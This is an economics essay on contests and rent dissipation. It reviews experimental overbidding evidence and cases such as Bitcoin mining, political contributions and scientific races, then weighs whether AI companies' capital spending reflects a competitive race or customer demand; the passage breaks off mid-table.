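*A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) reports that in all-pay auctions, groups of three or more usually spend more together than the prize is worth. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) found this with groups of 4, 8 and 12, and Allison and colleagues found it with groups of 3. Pairs of bidders don't consistently overspend, but their bids cluster near zero and near the top of the range instead of spreading evenly across it.

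Whether people overspend depends on the form of the contest, and in tournaments they generally don't. In these experiments, the participant with the best result wins, but the result depends partly on luck. Sheremeta reports that average effort has been close to the prediction since the first such experiment in 1987.

### Why people overspend

Some of the excess probably comes from mistakes. A confused participant who picks an outlay at random will spend half of the budget on average. Sheremeta tested this in 2011 with groups of four competing for a prize of 120. The predicted outlay was 22.5 whether participants had a budget of 60 or 40, since both budgets were large enough to allow it. Participants with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with 40 spent 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 expected from random choices.

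The two experiments in the review without significant overspending fit the explanation that people overspend by mistake, since both set low limits on spending. In one, participants competing for a prize of 72 could spend no more than 20. Mistakes can also explain why the excess grows with the number of players. As a group grows from two to nine, each player's predicted spending falls from 25% of the prize to about 10%, but a player who chooses at random spends as much as before. Chowdhury and Moffatt re-analysed Sheremeta's data with a different statistical model, in a comment also called *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, and again found support for this explanation. As Sheremeta acknowledges, though, a bigger budget also makes participants richer, and richer people may be willing to spend more.

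Mistakes in a raffle also cost fairly little. With four players and a prize of 100, each should spend 18.75 and expect a profit of 6.25. A player who spends twice that while the others spend the predicted amount still expects a profit of 2.5.

Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. In a 2010 experiment, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero after 30 rounds with a prize of 120. More than 40% of them still paid something, and those who did also tended to spend more when there was money to win. Some may have been confused or felt that the experimenter expected a bid.

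If every player values the pleasure of winning at w, they spend as if the prize were V + w instead of V. For spending to exceed the prediction by 72%, w would have to be 72% of the prize. That is just about believable for a prize of $8, where w would be $5.76. In a contest for billions, the pleasure of winning would have to grow with the prize to make much difference.

Concern for relative standing could lead contestants to spend more than the theory predicts. Suppose two players in a raffle for 100 care only about how much better they do than each other. Before counting what they spend, losing puts a player 100 behind and winning puts it 100 ahead, so each behaves as if the prize were 200. Each therefore spends 50 instead of 25, and together they use up the whole prize. Real people are less extreme, but Mago and colleagues estimated that 67% of participants in one experiment wanted to do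 better than the others, and that 51% got some pleasure from winning itself. Two states might well think about a race this way, since each one's power depends on how it compares with the other's.

People also tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. With a standard estimate of this bias, each of 15 players would spend 7% of the prize instead of 6%. But each of two players would spend 13% instead of 25%, so the bias can't explain why pairs overspend. Risk aversion can't explain it either, because it generally makes people spend less.

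### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is about as close to a pure raffle as any large industry gets. Miners' computers make enormous numbers of guesses, and the first miner to find a valid answer adds the next block of transactions to the record and receives new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of total computing power. About every two weeks, the system adjusts the difficulty so that a block arrives every ten minutes on average. Extra machines therefore improve their owner's chances without increasing the number of bitcoins, though they also make the system harder to attack.

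Since April 2024, miners have earned 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees for each block, or about 164,000 new bitcoins a year. At $80,000 each, the new bitcoins are worth $13.1 billion. If miners use 140 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which is within the range of recent estimates, and pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, their power costs $7 billion. That is 53% of the value of the new bitcoins, before they pay for buildings, staff and machines that become outdated within a few years.

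The raffle model suggests that these other costs take most of what is left. When a miner with 5% of the computing power adds a machine, 5% of that machine's winnings come from the miner's other machines, so the miner stops expanding when a machine costs 95% of what it brings in. If every miner's costs rise in proportion to its size and none has more than 5% of the computing power, miners together spend at least 95% of the reward.

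In any one year, the ratio could be very different. When the price of bitcoin doubles, existing miners make large profits until new machines arrive. When it halves, miners keep running as long as the reward covers their electricity, even if they will never recover what they paid for the machines.

### So little money in politics

Tullock asked in 1972 why there was so little money in American politics, given how much companies could gain from government decisions. In *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder compared campaign contributions with the value of the policies donors cared about.

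| Donors | Contributions | Government support at stake | Contributions as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence firms, 2000 | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | 0.01% |
| Oil and gas, 2000 | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | 2% |
| Crop producers and processors, 2000 | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | 0.015% |
| Sugar producers, 1985 | $192,000 | More than $5 billion over five years | 0.004% |

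These sums overstate the prizes, because a defence firm has to build the weapons it sells and so gains only the extra profit. But even if that profit were 5% of the contracts' value, contributions would be only 0.2% of that profit.

Legal limits on contributions don't explain the puzzle. Companies and unions gave to candidates through political action committees (PACs), but only 4% of PAC contributions were at or near the legal maximum. About 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC.

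Interest groups spent $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–98, about ten times what they gave through PACs. Sullivan and Ngo's *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025* puts the 2025 total at $5.08 billion, and Bloomberg Government puts it at about $5.3 billion. Either figure is less than 0.1% of federal spending.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions are small because they buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 articles on how PAC money affects votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, the money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. In their own analysis of the House of Representatives, the effect disappeared when they followed the same legislators over time. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in contributions averaging about $115. These donors probably give for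 much the same reasons they give to charity. If a company refuses to contribute, candidates can raise more from individuals instead, so the company has little leverage.

In a Tullock contest, this would mean that decisiveness is very low. If two equal sides together spend 0.2% of the prize, the decisiveness parameter r is 0.004, and a side that doubled its spending would raise its chance of winning from 50% to only 50.07%.

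The sugar subsidy is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate by Stratmann that the subsidy, which won by 267 votes to 146, would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions. If the estimate is right, $192,000 was enough to win the subsidy, and it is unclear why nobody bid against the sugar producers or why more industries didn't do the same. Part of the answer may be that a subsidy benefits every firm in an industry, including those that gave nothing, so each would rather let the others pay. The cost of the sugar subsidy was also spread over millions of customers, so none had much reason to fight it.

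### Drug companies' research

In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used internal data on individual research programmes at ten major drug companies. They found little sign that the firms were simply responding to each other's research spending, even though drug research looks like a patent race. After they allowed for events that affected all the firms, such as scientific advances, one firm's spending was only weakly related to its rivals'. A firm's research was also more productive when its rivals' research was going well, which suggests that firms learned from each other.

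The weak relationship counts less against contest theory than it seems to. In the raffle for 100, where two firms spend 25 each, if one raises its outlay to 30, the other's best response is to cut its own only to 24.8. So two firms can together spend half the prize competing while barely reacting to changes in each other's budgets. Cockburn and Henderson, whose funding came from the Sloan Foundation and four drug companies, accepted that their results did not rule out strategic behaviour.

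The finding about learning is stronger evidence. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's success leaves less for other firms to discover, but in this case it seems to have helped them. Cockburn and Henderson concluded that the more extreme forms of rent dissipation probably don't describe the drug industry well. They couldn't tell whether the firms did too much or too little research for society, because they had no measure of the research's value to patients.

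### Losing a race in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They send their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive's records to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had finished work on the same molecule before either could see the other's result.

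The losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners', so the loser got 44% of the pair's total. About 85% of losing projects still led to a publication. Losing also reduced citations to the scientists' later work by 20%.

Scientists thought losing was more likely and more damaging than the data suggest. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine having submitted a paper. On average, they put the chance that a rival would publish first at 27%, while the archive's records suggest about 3%. They also expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations, not 21%.

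These beliefs could make a big difference to spending. Suppose two equal teams that value only citations compete for 100 of them in an all-pay auction. If the loser gets 44, the formula for shared prizes predicts total spending worth 12 citations. If both teams wrongly believe the loser will get only 29, it predicts 42. So contestants can spend more than the real prizes justify even if they calculate correctly from their beliefs.

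A winner's reward also depended on its reputation. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65% of the citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%, less than its rival.

Most of the harm from these races doesn't appear in the teams' budgets. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists would have known beforehand to predict how many citations each structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were more likely to involve a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

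Important proteins might have worse structures simply because they are harder to study. To check, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to cover a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. The relationship between promise and low quality was weaker in these groups' work, which suggests that racing caused at least part of it. Other teams later redid many of the poor structures, usually with a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the structures harmed by racing has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An estimate based only on the original rivals' spending would leave this out.

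### Where rivals spend most of the prize

The contrast between Bitcoin and politics suggests that spending depends more on what an extra dollar gains than on the size of the prize. A miner who buys 1% more machines gets almost exactly 1% more of the reward, while a company that gives 1% more to politicians may gain nothing extra. American government contracts are worth far more than a year's new bitcoins, yet defence firms' political contributions are a tiny fraction of what miners spend on electricity.

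Spending also depends on how easily new contestants can enter. Anyone with cheap power and some machines can start mining, so high profits attract new miners, but a newcomer to drug research needs years of experience and a laboratory before it can compete. Contestants also have less incentive to spend when losers keep something of value. A miner who doesn't find the block gets nothing, but a biologist who comes second still has a paper, and a drug company can learn from a rival's discovery.

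The cases differ in so many ways that we can't separate these effects properly. We also have no good measure of the dissipation ratio in drug research or structural biology, so only Bitcoin and politics give even a rough idea of how much contestants spend relative to the prize.

### From students to corporate boards

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from students playing for small sums, and a large company has much more reason to calculate carefully. In a raffle between four equal rivals for $10 trillion, a company that spent twice the equilibrium amount would reduce its expected profit by $375 billion. But a company competing for transformative AI also has a harder problem, because it doesn't know the size of the prize or exactly how spending affects its chances, and it may get only one attempt. The students knew both, and many played dozens of rounds.

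The number of rivals matters when applying these results. The very large losses in Lim and colleagues' experiment came from groups of nine. Sheremeta's statistical model predicts overspending of only about 22% for two players who meet new opponents each round and have a budget equal to the prize. The model explains less than half of the variation between studies, so it can't give a reliable figure for companies.

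Players may also be more careful with their own money. Price and Sheremeta found that participants who had earned their budgets spent less than those who received them from the experimenter. Executives mostly spend shareholders' money, which could make them less careful, though shareholders and lenders can refuse to provide more. Tight budgets prevented significant overspending in the laboratory and might do the same for companies.

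Companies also choose whether to compete, whereas most participants in these experiments had to take part. People who start or fund a company in a race are likely to be unusually optimistic about winning or unusually keen to win. They could overspend more than students do, even if they are better at calculating the odds.

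## Does AI investment look like spending in a contest?

Five American technology companies are on course to spend about $2.5 trillion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets between 2024 and 2027. Some of this looks like spending in a contest, since the companies are building for overlapping markets and at least one chief executive talks openly about the danger of investing too little. But a company that lost the race could still use much of the equipment, and if the companies expected enough demand, they would spend the same total without a contest.

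### How much the companies spend

Wachter and Wachter collected the five companies' capital expenditure, or *capex*, from their accounts and forecasts. The sums in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
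| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Total as a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. None of the companies had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figure from contracts, leases and stated plans.

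The forecasts for 2026 are already too low. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their latest guidance for the whole year adds up to $720–740 billion. Adding Wachter and Wachter's figure for Oracle brings the total for the five companies to about $795 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies excluding Oracle will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

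Other totals differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they cover different companies. The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds SpaceX to the five American companies and finds that the six were spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Wachter and Wachter's table leaves out five smaller data-centre owners, including xAI and CoreWeave, that spent about $38 billion in 2025. The companies also account for leased equipment differently.

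Klein also uses the national accounts, which put American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP. This is close to Wachter and Wachter's 2.4%, but partly by coincidence. The national accounts cover every business's spending inside the United States, while Wachter and Wachter divide five companies' worldwide spending, including Amazon's on warehouses, by American GDP. The national-accounts figure averaged 1.3% between 2009 and 2024, so only about half of the 2.5% is new.

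Part of the growth in spending comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by over 90% in 2027 but shipments by only 36%, which implies that the average server will cost about 40% more. Newer servers are more capable, but TrendForce also points to shortages, especially of memory chips, and to suppliers who want payment in advance. A company competing for a prize has to pay these prices whatever their cause, but its computing power grows more slowly than its budget.

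Capex is also an imperfect measure of outlays, because it leaves out researchers' pay and electricity. Adding the AI laboratories' computing bills to the total would count some spending twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, its rent helps pay for a data centre that is already in Amazon's capex.

### Could a losing company get its money back?

Not all capex is an outlay, because a company can sell or rent out a data centre to recover part of its cost, and might even make a profit. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was getting many offers for its computing power "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". Susan Li, the chief financial officer, expected Meta to have valuable uses for its capacity whether or not its models were among the best.

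Zuckerberg had made a similar argument nine months earlier, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said Meta would build capacity early in case superintelligence arrived soon. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra capacity to improve its existing apps and advertising, and in the worst case it would slow construction until it needed more than it had already built. This differs from lobbying, where a client whose effort fails cannot put the spending to another use.

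These fallbacks protect a company much better against losing to a rival than against a disappointing prize. If one company falls behind, it can rent its chips to the leaders. But if AI turns out to be worth far less than expected, all the companies will have spare chips at once, and few customers will want them.

A company can also recover less of its spending as time passes. Fitzgerald reports that Google's servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure, have useful lives of six years. Its data centres last between seven and 40 years. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so $100 worth of chips would be worth about $56 after two years. A company can limit the risk by putting up buildings first and buying chips later. Li said Meta was doing this for 2028 and beyond, which would let it adjust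 to how quickly people adopt AI.

Other commitments are probably harder to adjust. At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capex for the year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic is also developing its own data centres, according to passages Klein quotes from the filing. These long commitments make Anthropic more like a firm in Loury's model, which pays at the start, than one that can stop spending when a rival wins.

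Recovering some of the money spent doesn't necessarily reduce dissipation. Suppose two firms compete in a raffle for $100 and each can recover half of its spending through resale, whoever wins. A dollar of spending then costs 50 cents, so each firm spends $50 instead of $25 and still loses $25 after resale. Gross spending equals the whole prize, but the dissipation ratio is still 0.5. Judging by capex alone could therefore make a contest look twice as wasteful as it is.

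### How much of the spending is racing?

Research and training look more like spending in a contest than serving customers does. Training a model uses up computing time, and the company may have little to show for it if a rival's model is better. Running a finished model for customers brings in money right away.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how much of their computing budgets three companies spent on research and training in 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion, or about 60%, on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The research and training share was 79% over nine months at MiniMax and 95% over six months at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The estimates for Anthropic come from press reports, and those for the other two come from listing documents.

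Anthropic's spending on computing has since fallen sharply relative to its revenue, from about $1.50 per dollar of revenue in 2025, on Epoch AI's figures, to 55 cents in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The two sources may define computing costs slightly differently, but the change is too large for that to explain most of it. Anthropic's revenue now covers all its computing costs, but it may still be racing, because a company can use the profit from serving customers to train its next model.

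The share of spending that goes to racing is harder to estimate for the five big spenders. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that a "substantial amount" of Meta's computing power went to training models so that it could be a leading laboratory, but he gave no figure. Klein notes that Amazon and Oracle have chosen to focus on selling computing power to others, while the other companies also supply their own laboratories. Amazon spends the most of the five, but much of the time it is more like a supplier to the contestants than a contestant. Not all of its capex is for AI, since only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to its cloud business.

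### Are they responding to rivals or to customers?

Executives give both reasons. On Meta's October 2025 call, Zuckerberg said the aim was to make Meta "the leading frontier AI lab". He also said, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025), "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting." Three months later, Meta announced capex of up to $135 billion for 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, described the company as racing to catch up after falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

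Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, emphasised the opportunity rather than the rivals. Fitzgerald quotes him as calling the growth of AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and admitting that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood: "We still have demand that exceeds supply." The sales figures support this, as revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew by 48% in a year and Google Cloud's more than doubled. Microsoft also cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

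High demand for computing power is weaker evidence against a contest than it seems, because the customers include laboratories that are racing each other. When a laboratory rents chips to train a better model than its rival's, the cloud company records a sale. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's 2027 capital spending rests partly on large orders from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the demand that executives describe may therefore come from the race.

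A company with no competitors can also fear underinvesting, so that fear doesn't prove there is a contest either. Suppose such a company is unsure how much capacity its customers will want, and loses $4 in profit for each unit it is short and $1 for each unit left over. It should build enough to meet demand four times out of five, so it will usually have capacity left over. If Meta could use any surplus for advertising, as Zuckerberg claims, overbuilding would be even cheaper.

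We also can't learn much from the companies' budgets rising together. Rivals in a raffle barely react to each other's budgets but all spend more when the prize grows, and a rise in customer demand could also lead all the companies to spend more. If racing between laboratories were the main cause, we might expect the companies with laboratories to have increased their capex fastest. Between 2024 and 2026, capex grew by a factor of 3.4 to 4 at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Of the two companies that mainly sell computing power, Amazon had the slowest growth, by a factor of 2.4, and Oracle had the fastest, by a factor of about 9.

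### Does the best model make the most money?

In a winner-take-all contest, falling behind should be disastrous. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a small test of this, because Mowshowitz thinks its models had slipped in practical quality relative to OpenAI's and others. Its revenue still rose by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. That was slow for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz also mentions customers' problems with its data-retention rules and a seasonal dip as possible reasons. The relative quality of its models seems to have affected its growth, but Anthropic kept far more business than the loser of an all-pay auction would.

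Meta did well financially even though its models lagged behind the leaders' in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was 28% higher than a year earlier and its net profit was $15.8 billion. Almost all of the revenue came from advertising, which AI can improve without being the best in the world.

An established company may have more to lose, though. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and Chittum reports fears that AI is taking customers from Google. Like a state that would suffer by losing, such a company has more at stake than the prize itself, so it may spend more than the profit from new AI products would justify.

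### What prize would justify the spending?

We can use the Tullock model to estimate the prize from the amount spent. Wachter and Wachter's spending figures for 2024 to 2027 total $2,452 billion. Five equal rivals in a lottery contest together spend four-fifths of the prize, so the prize would be worth about $3.1 trillion. Each company would spend $490 billion for a one-in-five chance of winning it and expect a profit of about $120 billion.

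The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Assumption | Implied prize |
|---|---|
| Five equal rivals, a lottery contest, and all capex counts as outlays | $3.1 trillion |
| Only two equal rivals | $4.9 trillion |
| Decisiveness (r) of 0.5 instead of 1 | $6.1 trillion |
| An all-pay auction | $2.5 trillion |
| Only capex above the 2022 level counts | $2.3 trillion |
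| The companies can recover half of their capex | $1.5 trillion |

Discounted at 10% a year, the spending was worth only $1.9 trillion at the start of 2024, which implies a prize of $2.4 trillion at that date. But the race may well continue after 2027, and further spending would imply a bigger prize.

The companies actually spend unequal amounts, which reveals a problem with the model. In a raffle with unequal rivals, each rival's valuation of the prize equals total spending divided by that rival's chance of losing. Amazon, which accounts for 29% of the total, would have to value the prize at $3.4 trillion. Oracle accounts for only 8% but would still have to value it at $2.7 trillion. Leading in AI seems unlikely to be worth nearly as much to Oracle as to Amazon. A better explanation is that Oracle builds data centres mainly for customers who have agreed to pay for them, in which case it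 isn't really a contestant.

A prize of $3.1 trillion also looks small beside some claims about transformative AI. Dario Amodei has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter assume that this would be like adding 300 million workers to the economy who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion a year in total. At a discount rate of 10%, a prize of $3.1 trillion is equivalent to a permanent income of $310 billion a year, which is 0.6% of that $52 trillion.

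The gap could mean that the companies think such powerful AI is unlikely or a long way off. They might instead expect it but think competition would pass nearly all of the benefit to customers. They may also doubt that spending more gives them much of an advantage. If r were 0.1, the same spending would be consistent with a prize of $31 trillion. Or they may be unable to borrow enough or buy enough chips. We can't tell from capex figures which explanation is right, so modest spending relative to the claims doesn't show that executives disbelieve them.

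### Do investors expect the race to use up its profits?

Under full dissipation, the companies as a group would expect no profit from the race, but we can't tell from the big companies' market value whether investors expect that. Klein's six were worth about $13.6 trillion together in early November 2026, but that includes their search, advertising, retail and software businesses. The expected profits in the five-company raffle total only about $0.6 trillion, which would be hard to detect in market values when Alphabet alone lost $500 billion in one day after its third-quarter results.

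Anthropic is a better test because AI is its whole business. Its shares were worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of their first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of that. Investors expect large profits. PitchBook (2026) calculated that even Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, at least five times its annual rate in the third quarter of 2026.

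This valuation doesn't fit the prize of $3.1 trillion. In a lottery contest, a rival with probability p of winning spends p(1 − p) times the prize, so its expected profit is p² times the prize. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance, a value of $1.75 trillion implies a prize of nearly $16 trillion. Even with a one-in-two chance, the prize would have to be $7 trillion. The most natural explanation is that investors expect several companies to make large profits, though they may also be too optimistic.

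A high valuation for one successful laboratory is compatible with full dissipation at the start of the race, because the losers' losses may cancel the winner's profit, as in Posner's example. To test for full dissipation, we would need the returns on all the laboratories that investors have funded, including those that failed, and what the big companies spent on their own laboratories.

Current profits are weak evidence of whether AI investment is spending in a contest. A fast-growing company might break even because it is investing in future profits or because competition is using them up. Anthropic, for example, came fairly close to breaking even in the first nine months of 2026, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion, or about 4% of revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. Its net loss was $104 billion, but over 90% of that came from noncash changes in the accounting value of its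 convertible notes and other financing.

Falls in share prices offer some evidence that investors think the companies are spending too much. Meta's shares fell sharply when it announced its spending plans in October 2025, and Amazon's and Alphabet's fell after they reported results a year later. If the last dollar of capex brought in exactly a dollar, a slightly larger budget shouldn't have made a company less valuable. But Amazon and Alphabet also missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings, so we can't attribute their falls to capex alone.

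### The same spending without a contest

Wachter and Wachter explain the $2,452 billion without assuming any rivalry. In their main model, companies invest because AI has made their equipment more productive.

1. In 2022, the companies spent $155 billion, which Wachter and Wachter assume was just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they owned $620 billion worth.
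2. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7, the companies want about $1,670 billion worth.
3. They spend $155 billion on replacements in the first year, about $1,050 billion on expansion and about $1,250 billion on replacements over the next three years. Together, these make up the $2,452 billion.

Citing Dasgupta and Stiglitz, Wachter and Wachter accept that this estimate of the rise in productivity could be too high, because companies may each be investing in the hope of a market share that they can't all have. They also warn that the boom may be a bubble. But they point out that companies trying to protect a monopoly would invest less than the technology justified, in which case the true rise would be larger than 2.7-fold.

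To check how much the contest matters, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranged from 2-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. They conclude that the companies must expect a large rise even if each one ignores its rivals. This doesn't rule out a contest, because equipment that attracts a rival's customers can be very productive for its owner.

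The amount companies invest does not by itself show whether they are in a contest. Suppose each company in two industries invests until its last dollar brings in exactly a dollar. In the first industry, that dollar comes entirely from new services that people would otherwise have gone without. In the second, 40 cents comes from new services and 60 cents from rivals' customers. Capex could be identical in both industries, although only the second has a contest. The Bank for International Settlements' working paper on the AI investment race therefore has to assume a particular form of rivalry to estimate how much of the investment is excessive.

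### Evidence that could separate racing from demand

Customers' spending records would be the most direct evidence. Sacra reports that just over 11,900 customers, each generating at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. If researchers could see what these customers paid every laboratory, they could measure how much of a new model's revenue was taken from rivals and how much was new spending. These records would still miss small businesses and individuals, who might switch more easily.

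Unexpected delays could also help test whether AI investment looks like spending in a contest. When suppliers deliver Microsoft's capacity late, its customers can switch to another cloud company or wait. If they mostly switch, extra capacity at one company takes business from the others. The test works best when other companies have room for new customers, but most of them seem to be short of capacity at present too.

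Regular figures on how companies use their computing power would show whether training budgets rise after a rival releases a better model. Computing used to serve customers should instead follow the number of people using the company's services. Share prices could provide a similar test. When a company unexpectedly announces more capital spending, its rivals' shares should fall if investors expect those rivals to lose customers to it, but rise if investors see the announcement as a sign of growing demand.

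The price of renting chips may eventually provide the clearest evidence of whether companies are racing or serving customers. While the price is high, they have good reason to build in either case. If it fell a long way, a company building for customers would slow down, as Zuckerberg said Meta would in the worst case, while a company mainly afraid of losing the race might keep building.

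## Does an AI race spend more than society should want?

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million improving its model and earns an extra $12 million as a result. The laboratory is $2 million better off. But if $7 million of the extra money is profit that its rivals used to make, the industry as a whole has lost $5 million. Customers may have gained, though. If the better model is worth $9 million more to them than they pay for it, society is $4 million better off. In general,

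society's gain = the laboratory's gain − profit taken from rivals + benefits it can't charge for

Economists call the profit a firm takes from rivals *business stealing*. *Uncaptured benefits* are benefits that the firm can't charge for. A profit-seeking laboratory spends until its last dollar brings in exactly a dollar, so that dollar adds nothing to its profit. For society, the laboratory therefore spends too much if business stealing is larger than uncaptured benefits, and too little if it is smaller.

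Both forces are probably strong in AI. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A leading model loses half its revenue share within about twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. Cloud companies' capital spending is also partly defensive, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers and its partnerships with AI labs.

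But customers are getting much more for their money. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. The OECD found a slower fall of nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 50% a year, according to Yicai's *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), a Chinese business commentary.

### The case that AI companies invest too much

*The AI investment race*, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul's working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models the AI boom as a contest in which firms compete over time for a few dominant positions. Each firm counts what it would gain from a dominant position but ignores what the others would lose if it succeeded. Firms can also borrow and take stakes in one another. If revenue disappoints, the boom turns into a bust, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust.

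Calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, the model implies that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount in a baseline the paper describes as conservative. If demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer new purchases, the figure rises to about three times.

The elasticity of demand matters so much because new data centres mostly serve new uses when customers respond strongly to lower prices. If customers respond weakly, extra capacity mainly pushes prices down, so more of its owner's revenue is taken from rivals.

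The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same author's contest model to estimate how the AI sector's *net economic surplus* (revenue minus capex and debt service) changes with total investment between 2025 and 2030. In one scenario AI earns the full expected revenue, and in the other its productivity falls by half and some financing becomes unavailable. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes investment higher, and it could become negative in adverse scenarios. If we treat the sector's revenue as the prize and ignore debt, a surplus of zero is full dissipation.

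That measure covers the firms but leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Five equal firms build computing capacity at a cost of 1 per unit and share the market's revenue in proportion to their capacity. Revenue equals 20 times the square root of total capacity, so the elasticity of demand is 2.

| Total capacity | Revenue | Firms' combined profit | Customers' gain | Society's gain |
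|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (best for the firms) | 200 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 324 (what five rivals build) | 360 | 36 | 360 | 396 |
| 400 (best for society) | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The five rivals build 324 units of capacity, more than three times the amount that would maximise their combined profit but a fifth less than would be best for society. At that level, an extra unit earns its owner what it costs. It also lowers the price, so the other four firms lose 0.44 and customers gain 0.56, a net gain to society of 0.12. Someone who looked only at the firms' profit would conclude that they had built far too much.

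The table also shows that over-investment is only partly wasted. Raising spending from 100 to 324 costs the firms 224 and brings in 160 of extra revenue, so their combined profit falls by only 64. Similarly, if the BIS working paper is right that a third of AI investment is above the efficient level, the loss to society is less than a third of the spending, because the extra data centres are still of some use.

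### Debt and early commitment

In the BIS working paper, firms rush to invest early to get a head start, which makes a bust more likely. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will earn either 160 or 20, with equal probability, depending on how much people use AI. A firm that waits a year to find out will build only if demand is high, so it expects a profit of 30. A firm that builds now expects to lose 10. But if only one of two firms builds now, it takes business worth 45 from the other. Each firm's expected profit is then as follows.

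| | Its rival waits | Its rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 30 | −15 |
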